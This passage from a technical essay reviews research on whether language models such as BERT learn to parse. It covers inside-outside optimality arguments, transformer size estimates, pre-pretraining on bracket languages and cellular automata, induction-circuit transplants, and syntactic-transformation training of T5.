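Zhao and colleagues proved the first premise. They conclude that training on such text may encourage a network to learn the algorithm or the quantities it computes, which is a weaker claim than the full argument would make.

The first premise holds because a model minimises its loss by predicting the true probabilities, and inside-outside can compute these. For a single gap, the calculation is

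```
P(word | other words)  =  sum over A of  P(A → word) × outside(A) / sum over B of outside(B)
```

A and B range over the word classes that could fill the gap, and outside(A) is the probability of generating the rest of the sentence with an A in that position. Suppose the outside values are 0.03 for a noun, 0.01 for an adjective and zero for everything else. The gap is then a noun with probability 0.75. If 2 per cent of nouns are *keys* and no adjectives are, the model should give *keys* a probability of 0.015.

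The second premise is false for natural text because a PCFG loses some of the information that helps predict it, as the perplexities in the earlier table show. A model that also uses meaning can achieve a lower loss on English than inside-outside with such a grammar. BERT's good predictions of English are therefore evidence that it does more than run this algorithm, or does something else entirely.

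The third premise fails even for networks trained on text from a PCFG. The best masked network in Jumelet and Zuidema's experiments had a perplexity 11 per cent above the lowest possible. A gap of that size can come with much worse parsing. When Zhao and colleagues kept only the 20 most common phrase types in their version of inside-outside, perplexity rose by 8.6 per cent and F1 fell from 78.8 to 71.9. With only ten phrase types, perplexity rose by 17 per cent and F1 fell to 60.3. The two studies used different grammars, so their figures give only a rough idea of how well a nearly optimal network parses. Allen-Zhu and Li also warn that training may not find an optimal solution even when one exists.

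The fourth premise rests on a confusion between predictions and a way of computing them. A program that listed every possible tree and added up their probabilities would make the same predictions as the inside-outside algorithm, but would be far too slow for long sentences.

The theorem also applies only to masked prediction, and Zhao and colleagues leave GPT-style models for future work. For next-word prediction, Jumelet and Zuidema calculated the best probabilities with another dynamic-programming method:

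```
P(next word | earlier words)  =  P(earlier words + next word) / P(earlier words)
```

Each term on the right is the total probability of all sentences that begin with those words. A similar optimality argument could therefore start from this method, but it would need the same three additional premises.

### How large would the network have to be?

If inside-outside needed an impossibly large transformer, we could rule out the idea that BERT runs it. Zhao and colleagues worked out the size of a transformer that runs the algorithm exactly for their English grammar, with one attention head per nonterminal, and then looked for a smaller approximation. These are the requirements for a 25-word sentence:

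| | Heads per layer | Numbers in each state | Layers | F1 on the treebank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact version | 1,600 | 80,000 | 50 | 78.8 |
| Approximate version | 15 | 1,275 | 51 | 71.3 |
| BERT-base | 12 | 768 | 12 | – |

The approximation keeps only the 20 most frequent phrase types and the 45 most frequent word classes. Because the probabilities of different phrase types tend to vary together, it then compresses the 20 phrase-type probabilities into 15 numbers. This compression lowers F1 by less than one point.

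The approximate version is close to BERT in width and number of heads, but it has over four times as many layers. Its layer count and state size also grow with sentence length. For 100 words, it would need 201 layers and 4,275 numbers in each state, whereas BERT-base always has 12 layers. These constructions also differ from BERT in using a simpler function than softmax for attention.

None of this proves that BERT is too small to run the inside-outside algorithm, because a more efficient construction might need fewer layers. The estimates do show that a few attention heads are enough for fairly good parsing, which removes one objection to the idea that BERT could run it.

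### Making the grammar more like English

Jumelet and Zuidema tried to make an artificial grammar more like natural language by making it much larger. An ordinary treebank grammar treats all noun phrases alike, so it cannot capture the tendency of subjects and objects to contain different words. They used state splitting, which divides each nonterminal into more specialised versions and merges them again if the split does not help predict the text. Five rounds turned 96 nonterminals into 718. Of the resulting 2.5 million rules, 2.2 million produce individual words.

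Word frequencies in the generated text follow Zipf's law almost exactly as they do in the original, and sequences of two or more words resemble the original more closely than those from a grammar without state splitting. However, the generated sentences tend to be shorter, and the grammar inherits the mistakes of the automatic parser that annotated the books. Most importantly, the higher perplexity shows that even millions of rules do not capture everything that makes an English word predictable.

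*Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* (by Parley and two colleagues) takes a different approach, introducing simple random grammars in which one property, ambiguity, can be varied. Every rule produces two or three symbols, and no two nonterminals can produce the same pair or triple. The setting f controls the ambiguity and is the fraction of all possible pairs and triples that the grammar allows.

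As f rises, local ambiguity becomes more common, because the pair *a b* inside a phrase *a b c* is more likely to be a possible phrase itself. Eventually whole strings become ambiguous too, and even an ideal parser cannot always tell which symbol is at the top of the tree.

The paper also proposes how a network could learn to parse these strings. Suppose that *a b* and *c a* are both ways to write the same nonterminal. The rest of the string depends on that nonterminal, not on which pair expresses it, so both pairs have the same statistical relationship with the top symbol. A learner can therefore group them together, treat them as one symbol, and repeat the process one level higher. The correlations get weaker when there are more rules, so the learner needs more examples:

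```
examples needed  ≈  (p²/2)^(1−L) × v × m₃ × m₂^(L−1)

m₂ = f × v      m₃ = f × v²
```

The grammar has L levels with v symbols at each. Each symbol has m₂ rules of length two and m₃ of length three, and p is the probability of using a length-two rule. With three levels and f fixed at a quarter, the number of examples needed grows with the fifth power of v, so doubling v requires 32 times as much data. If f instead falls as 1/v, which keeps ambiguity low, doubling v requires only four times as much.

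Convolutional networks matched these predictions at low, medium and high ambiguity. A transformer also matched them at low ambiguity, the only level reported for it. The task gives the network more help than language modelling does, because every training string comes with the symbol at the top of its tree. All the branches also have the same depth. Still, researchers can use this kind of grammar to test whether ambiguity itself leads a network to parse. Comparing cfg3f with English cannot isolate the effect of ambiguity, because the two differ in many other ways.

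### What a known grammar makes possible

The simplicity of artificial grammars is also their main advantage. Researchers know the correct trees and, unlike with English, can also choose how difficult the parse is and calculate the best possible predictions.

Jumelet and Zuidema used the known word probabilities of an artificial grammar to relate a probe's performance to a model's errors. They compared the probe's confidence in each word's true class with the distance between the model's probability for the word and the correct one. The correlation was −0.51, so the probe tended to do worse where the model predicted worse. They conclude that a model has to represent word classes to predict well, but the correlation alone does not establish this, since rare words could be hard for both the model and the probe. They could not have measured this correlation on natural text, because nobody knows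 the correct probability of an English word in its context.

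## Does anything learned from a formal language carry over to natural text?

The comparisons so far have all looked for similarities between separate networks. A more direct test is to train a single network on a formal language, then on natural text, and check whether the parts that handled the formal language still matter. Two separate networks can have similar attention heads by coincidence, but if one network keeps relying on the same heads after the switch, the two tasks share at least some machinery.

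Researchers call the first phase, training on a formal language, pre-pretraining. It often lasts only a few hundred steps. It is meant to reduce the amount of natural text a model needs, so most studies measure how well the model predicts text and provide little evidence about how it handles phrases.

### Brackets before English

*Between Circuits and Chomsky* (Hu, Petty and colleagues, 2025) compares four formal languages. 1-Dyck has one type of bracket. k-Dyck has k types, which must close in the reverse of the order they opened. In k-Shuffle Dyck, every bracket must still close, but pairs may cross. Each string in ww is a sequence followed by a copy of itself.

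They trained Pythia models with 160 million parameters on one of these languages and then on about 665 million tokens of web text. Besides the loss on web text, they measured accuracy on the grammar test BLiMP and the loss on passages that repeat a list of nouns, where a good model should find the second copy easy to predict. For each formal language, these are the results with the best length of first phase that they tried:

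| First phase | Example | Loss on web text | BLiMP (%) | Loss on repeated lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.780 | 71.0 | 3.393 |
| Web text | – | 3.754 | 71.0 | 3.354 |
| 1-Dyck | `((()))` | 3.760 | 71.7 | 3.373 |
| k-Dyck | `([{}])` | 3.743 | 71.9 | 3.338 |
| k-Shuffle Dyck | `([{])}` | 3.741 | 71.8 | 3.297 |
| ww | `123123` | 3.792 | 71.4 | 3.341 |
| Random integers | – | 3.798 | 71.2 | 3.409 |

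k-Shuffle Dyck gave the lowest loss on web text. The random integers raised it, so extra training on just any sequence is not enough. Hu and colleagues also generated strings that matched the short token sequences of k-Shuffle Dyck but ignored its bracket rule. These helped less than the real language, which suggests that the rule itself matters.

The grammatical gains are all under one point, smaller than the 1.1-point spread in the score without a first phase. The gain on repeated lists is much clearer, at 0.096 with a spread of about 0.01. A first phase on ordinary web text reduced loss two-thirds as much as one on k-Shuffle Dyck. Some of the benefit may therefore come from training in two phases, each with its own learning-rate schedule, rather than from brackets.

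A one-billion-parameter model trained first on k-Shuffle Dyck needed 1.10 billion tokens, including the brackets, to reach the loss that a model without that first phase reached after 1.63 billion, a saving of 33 per cent. In the smaller models, a first phase of about 30 million k-Shuffle Dyck tokens worked best, and longer ones helped less.

### Keeping half the heads

To find out whether the model reused what it had learned, Hu and colleagues ran a pruning test:

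1. They trained the model on k-Shuffle Dyck.
2. A pruning algorithm selected half of the attention heads, keeping the loss on brackets as low as it could.
3. They trained the whole model, with all its heads, on web text.
4. In the finished model, they kept only the selected half and replaced the output of every other head with its average.

The selected half of the heads beat randomly chosen halves on both web text and BLiMP (p well below 0.001), and it also beat the half that the algorithm had discarded. If the model had built its handling of English from scratch, the selected half should have done no better than any other. It did not match the full model, so the discarded heads had become useful too.

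This is good evidence that heads which mattered for brackets also matter for English, but it doesn't show what those heads do. A head that can find relevant tokens far back in the text would be useful in both phases, whether or not it tracks syntax. The algorithm may favour heads that help predict any sequence, so a stricter control would be to select half the heads in the same way from a model whose first phase used web text.

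Hu and colleagues think the selected heads, which handled brackets, mostly deal with syntax, because keeping only those heads lowered scores on BLiMP's morphology tests more than on its tests of syntax and meaning. However, the morphology tests include subject-verb agreement, which is the standard test of sentence structure.

### A language without phrases

The language in the pruning test has no phrase tree. Its example string contains three pairs:

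```
token       (   [   {   ]   )   }
position    1   2   3   4   5   6

pairs       1–5     2–4     3–6
```

The spans 1–5 and 3–6 overlap, and neither contains the other, so no constituency tree can include both. What the model carried over from this language therefore cannot have been a method for combining adjacent phrases into larger ones.

In the program that generates k-Shuffle Dyck strings, the probability of the next token depends only on how many brackets of each type are open. A network could therefore predict it perfectly by keeping one count per type, without matching particular brackets. Hu and colleagues expected the language to transfer well partly for this reason. They argue that transformers learn a language more robustly if a program can recognise it by simple counting, which is possible for k-Shuffle Dyck but not for k-Dyck with two or more bracket types.

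k-Dyck does have a tree, since each pair encloses a complete string. Yet its results on web text and BLiMP were almost the same as those of k-Shuffle Dyck, and it needed about twice as long a first phase. On these measures, having a phrase tree brought no extra benefit.

A much smaller experiment gives a slight hint in the other direction. In *Transfer of Structural Knowledge from Synthetic Languages*, Budnikov and Yamshchikov (2025) trained models with eight million parameters on nested or crossing brackets, then adapted part of each network to English. They scored the models by how much more probable the right answer was than the wrong one, on a logarithmic scale. Models trained on crossing brackets scored higher on average over 12 simple tasks (0.22 against 0.16), but those trained on nested brackets scored higher on subject-verb agreement (0.45 against 0.36). Each task had only ten questions,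 so the difference could easily be due to chance.

A test of whether parsing carries over would need to start with a language where parsing helps prediction, such as cfg3f or the imitation English of Zhao and colleagues. Researchers could train a model on that language and identify the boundary-linking heads, then train it on natural text and measure whether the same heads still connect the ends of adjacent phrases. None of the studies discussed here does this.

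### Better retrieval in larger models

*Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) tested the grammatical explanation in models with 500 million to 7 billion parameters. The main experiments covered 12 combinations of three model sizes and four mixtures of natural text, code and mathematics, with 21 billion training tokens each. A gain counted as stable if its average over the second half of training exceeded its standard deviation across checkpoints.

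After a first phase on k-Shuffle Dyck, the average score on ten general benchmarks showed a stable gain in 10 of the 12 combinations, while BLiMP showed a stable gain in only one. The loss on repeated lists fell in all 12, and the fall was stable in seven. The benchmarks that improved most consistently included LAMBADA, where the model predicts the last word of a passage from the preceding text. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that the first phase teaches long-range retrieval, the ability to find and use something earlier in the text, and that grammar has little to do with the gains.

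The benefit persisted with longer training. On one mixture, a 3-billion-parameter model with a first phase had a higher benchmark average after 63 billion tokens than a model without one had after 84 billion. With 7 billion parameters, the average gain was smaller (0.6 points) but positive at every reported checkpoint.

They also tried other first phases at 3 billion parameters. MP-Struct Core is a bracket language with markers that show which brackets belong together. Cellular automata are grids of cells that change step by step according to a fixed rule, and the model has to predict the successive grids. In the Set task, the model copies a sequence but leaves out repeated tokens, turning `1 2 2` into `1 2`. These are the average changes compared with having no first phase:

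| First phase | Ten benchmarks (points) | BLiMP (points) | Loss on repeated lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Shuffle Dyck | +1.3 | +0.5 | −0.063 |
| MP-Struct Core | +0.9 | +0.6 | −0.044 |
| Cellular automata | +1.2 | +1.3 | −0.082 |
| Set | −7.2 | −2.3 | +0.587 |

Training on cellular automata, which have no grammar, helped about as much as training on brackets. This seriously weakens the idea that transfer depends on grammar-like structure in the first language. But the table does not single out retrieval either, because BLiMP scores improved or worsened together with the other two measures in all four rows.

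BLiMP was also too unstable in these experiments to detect a small effect. In one 3-billion-parameter run, the difference due to the first phase was +3.0 points after 21 billion tokens and −15.5 after 100 billion. Variation this large could easily hide a gain of 0.8 points, like the one Hu and colleagues found, especially since most configurations were trained only once. The retrieval measure averages the loss over the whole passage, including the ordinary sentences around the lists, so a model that just predicts English a little better will also improve on it.

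### A circuit that researchers can transplant

One well-known mechanism for retrieval is the induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences. It needs two kinds of attention head:

```
text:  a  b  c  ...  a  b  →  c

previous-token head    at c, records that b came just before
induction head         at the second b, looks for a token that came after b,
                       finds c and predicts it again
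```

In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) showed that this circuit can account for most of the benefit of a first phase of training on natural language. They trained 127-million-parameter models on English, German, Turkish, k-Shuffle Dyck or sequences of English word classes, then reset the parts of the network tied to the vocabulary and trained on new English text. After 10 million words, the best first phase on English had lowered perplexity by 45 per cent, compared with 37 per cent for Turkish, 35 per cent for German, 20 per cent for word classes and 11 per cent for k-Shuffle Dyck.

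They then copied parts of the English-trained network into a random one. In a second experiment they did the reverse, replacing those parts of the English-trained network with random weights. The table gives the percentage of the original benefit that remained after 30 million words of the second phase:

| Parts | Only these copied | Only these replaced |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | 14 | 30 |
| Six heads of the circuit | 15 | 59 |
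| First layer and six random heads | 37 | 28 |
| First layer and the six heads of the circuit | 79 | 6 |

The first layer supplies a constant signal that the previous-token heads depend on. Fittschen and colleagues wrote a circuit of this kind into a random network by hand, using measurements of the trained network but none of its weights. The resulting network reached a perplexity of 70.5, compared with 70.9 after the full first phase and 88.4 without a first phase. The hand-built circuit contains no knowledge of any language, so the early benefit of English did not come from syntax.

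The result for word classes supports the same conclusion. Sequences such as determiner, noun, verb preserve much of English sentence structure, so a model that carried syntax over from its first phase should have kept an advantage. Instead, the advantage rose and fell with the induction heads and was gone after 100 million words. Perplexity is a coarse measure, though, and might not reveal a specific improvement in grammar.

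k-Shuffle Dyck behaved differently. Its model had no induction circuit after the first phase and formed one no earlier than an ordinary model did. Its advantage peaked at about 15 per cent, before any of the models had induction heads, and then shrank to about 5 per cent. After 300 million words it still had a perplexity of 32.2, compared with 32.9 after a first phase on English and 33.2 without one. Fittschen and colleagues leave this lasting benefit unexplained.

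Cellular automata seem to encourage the retrieval mechanism more directly. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026), each sequence follows its own randomly chosen rule, which the model has to infer from the earlier grids. The trained models had 22 times as many heads that match repeated tokens as untrained ones. Lee and colleagues also randomised one type of weight at a time before switching to natural text, and performance fell most when they randomised the attention weights. The feedforward weights were less useful, and on web text the models did better when these were randomised. Attention heads find information in the context, so these results fit the idea that the model carries over ways of doing that.

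### How long the benefit lasts

The head start from a first phase on English shrank as the ordinary model formed its own induction circuit, between about 15 and 30 million words. Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, found a similar limit for synthetic data. They first trained a model with 336 million parameters on k-Shuffle Dyck or cellular automata. Both helped when the model then trained on only 50 or 100 million tokens of natural text, but neither helped with a billion tokens and the best starting weights.

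Some of what looks like transferred knowledge may be a correction of poorly chosen starting weights. Stern and colleagues first reproduced one of the results for cellular automata and got a 5.4 per cent improvement in perplexity. They then changed the scale of the token vectors' random starting values. This change alone improved the ordinary model by 9.0 per cent, and the model trained first on cellular automata no longer had an advantage.

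In a comparison of models that used the same total computation, training on synthetic data first never gave a lower loss on natural text than training only on natural text, even when the latter meant repeating the same 100 million tokens many times. Training on synthetic data first also gave no benefit to an 881-million-parameter model trained on 50 billion tokens.

This seems to contradict Yamaguchi and colleagues, who still saw gains at 100 billion tokens. The two studies used different architectures, and one mainly measured loss while the other mainly measured benchmark performance. Stern and colleagues also point out that Yamaguchi and colleagues did not vary the starting weights. Both of the more sceptical studies cite a replication in which the original gain did not appear consistently across model sizes, tokenizers and languages. The size of the benefit depends on training details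 unrelated to grammar.

In another experiment that bears on the pruning test, Stern and colleagues kept measuring the loss on the synthetic data after the switch, and it began to rise immediately. Part of the reason may be that the model stopped assigning probability to tokens it no longer saw. But the loss on computer code rose in the same way when the first phase used code, which shares much of its vocabulary with natural text. A head can therefore remain important after the switch even if it no longer performs its original function.

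### Grammar or retrieval?

The improvements are better described as gains in retrieval than in grammar. Both Pythia and the larger models got better at predicting repeated lists, but results on BLiMP, a test of grammatical knowledge, were weak or inconsistent. Training on languages without phrase trees works as well as training on k-Dyck, and training on cellular automata also works, even though they are not a language.

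However, retrieval is a problematic explanation of why k-Shuffle Dyck helps. Yamaguchi and colleagues argue that predicting a closing bracket requires finding its opening bracket, whereas the Set task only requires remembering which tokens have occurred. But k-Shuffle Dyck requires only keeping counts, as its generating program shows, while Set requires copying tokens in their original order, so the model has to find its place in the input. By that reasoning, Set should have been the better training for retrieval, but it performed very badly.

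Training on the copying language ww improved the loss on repeated lists about as much as training on k-Dyck did, but it did not lower the loss on ordinary web text, so better copying is evidently not enough for better language modelling. The one study that looked for induction heads after a first training phase on k-Shuffle Dyck found none.

A weaker version of the retrieval explanation avoids these problems. Early in training, an ordinary model mostly learns which tokens tend to follow the last few tokens. Training on a language in which distant tokens matter could push attention heads to collect information from the whole context, by counting in one case and by matching in another. Such heads would be a useful starting point for natural text, and pruning them would hurt performance. This would also explain why the benefit fades once the ordinary model has trained on enough text to learn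 to do the same. This is only a hypothesis, but researchers could test it by measuring how far back the heads attend just before and just after the switch to natural text.

The grammatical explanation could still account for a small part of the effect. Training first on any of the four formal languages raised BLiMP scores slightly, while training first on web text did not. Detecting an effect of that size would take many training runs per condition and a test focused on long subjects, such as *The keys to the cabinet*, where representing the structure helps a model most.

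### Shared mechanisms without a shared parser

Another way to look for common machinery is to train separate models on different kinds of text and compare the mechanisms that develop. Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026), in *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, did this for three mechanisms that researchers have found in many language models:

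- **Induction heads** complete repeated sequences, as described above.
- **Function vectors** summarise what the earlier text implies about the current task. If researchers add such a vector to the states of a model that has not seen that text, the model makes better predictions.
- **Self-repair**, also called the Hydra effect, occurs when researchers disable one component and later components make up for some of the loss.

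Rohweder and colleagues measured them as follows:

```
induction head     attention from the second A to the token that followed the first A
function vector    rise in the right token's score when the vector is added
self-repair        later layer's support for the right token, with an earlier layer removed
                   minus its support when nothing is removed
```

If a layer normally adds 2.0 to the correct token's score but adds 2.6 after an earlier layer is removed, its self-repair is 0.6.

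One model was trained on text from a hierarchical grammar, in which documents consist of sentences, and sentences consist of subjects, verbs and objects. Another was trained on n-gram text, where each token depends only on a fixed number of preceding tokens. The comparison model was OLMo-1B, an open model trained on natural text.

| | Hierarchical grammar | N-gram text | Natural text |
|---|---|---|---|
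| Induction heads | appear at about 6,000 steps | absent | appear on a similar path |
| Function vectors | strengthen after about 6,000 steps | absent | not measured |
| Self-repair | stronger than on natural text | absent | present |
| Structural probe, UUAS | about 90 in layers 5 to 10 | not reported | not reported |

The grammar-trained model thus resembles the natural-text model in two of the three mechanisms, and the n-gram model resembles neither. Rohweder and colleagues conclude that hierarchy in the data produces all three. To support this, they trained small models on simpler sequences with and without a hidden variable that affects the whole sequence. The two groups of models differed by 1.8 to 4.5 standard deviations on every measure except self-repair between whole layers, where the result was weaker.

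But hierarchy in this study includes more than phrases. In the grammar, every document has its own random set of common and rare words, so a model can predict better by tracking which words have already occurred. The n-gram text uses the same table of probabilities throughout, so earlier text offers no such help. The simpler sequences consist of fixed-length segments with no phrase boundaries. Induction heads could therefore result from patterns that span a document, and phrase structure might contribute nothing. Researchers could separate the effects of phrase structure and word frequency by using a grammar with nested phrases but the same word frequencies in every document, and n-gram text whose word frequencies vary between documents.

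An induction head would be a poor parser. The only repeated word in *The keys to the cabinet are rusty* is *the*. After the second *the*, an induction head that ignored capitalization would predict *keys*. It cannot connect *keys* to *are*, because it matches identical tokens, not grammatical relations. Induction heads also appear after training on cellular automata, which have no phrases.

The probe result is more relevant to parsing. A UUAS of about 90 shows that tree distances can be decoded from the grammar-trained model, but without the same measurement on OLMo-1B, it cannot show that the two models represent trees in the same way, let alone compute them in the same way.

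Self-repair also affects the comparison because, if later layers compensate for a disabled head, an intervention will understate what the head normally does. This may be one reason redirecting GPT-2's subject-verb heads had so little effect. Grammar-trained models also show self-repair, so a small change after blocking their boundary-linking heads would not mean that the heads normally do nothing.

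### Training on syntactic transformations

The clearest case of transferred syntax comes from a model that received direct training on it. Lindemann, Koller and Titov (2024), in *Strengthening Structural Inductive Biases by Pre-training to Perform Syntactic Transformations*, started with T5-base, a Google model already pretrained on natural text. They ran an automatic parser on 2.1 million English sentences and created random instructions for rearranging each dependency tree. The instructions assign an operation to a grammatical relation:

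```
sentence                        The guard opened the door
object → reverse                the door The guard opened
object → bracket                The guard opened ( obj the door )
```

The model was given the instructions and the sentence but not the tree, so it had to infer which words formed the object. After this phase, some of its attention heads linked words to the instructions for their grammatical roles. For example, a head in layer 10 attended from objects to the instruction for objects. Lindemann and colleagues counted a head as such a look-up head if it put at least half its attention on a single position and that position held the right instruction in more than 70 per cent of cases.

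They then fine-tuned the model on ten new tasks made from the same operations, this time replacing the instructions with a set of adjustable vectors. Blocking the connection between those vectors and the look-up heads for the relevant relations lowered accuracy by 30 percentage points on average, while blocking the same number of randomly chosen look-up heads lowered it by less than one point. The model had clearly reused heads that respond to particular grammatical relations, and the random look-up heads are a much stricter control than randomly chosen heads of any kind.

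The training also helped with realistic tasks. With 100 examples, accuracy at turning active sentences into passive ones rose from 40.2 to 57.9 per cent. Training T5 to write out dependency trees raised it only to 45.0, so practice in using the structure seems to help more than practice in describing it. In dividing sentences into short phrases, the proportion of sentences with every phrase correct rose from 34.4 to 53.8 per cent. Performance did not improve on a task that emphasises a verb by turning it into a noun, and blocking the look-up heads did no more harm there than blocking random ones.

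These heads perform only part of the computation. A look-up head can attend to the instruction for objects only if the word's state already marks it as an object, and the masking test does not show how earlier layers determine this. Masking the look-up heads also did not reduce accuracy on adverbial clauses, which the syntax heads in BERT handled poorly too. T5 had learned from natural text before the experiment, and an automatic parser supplied the structure behind every training example. Bracket languages provide neither natural text nor its parses, which may be why researchers have found heads that follow grammatical relations after training like T5's but not after pre-pretraining.
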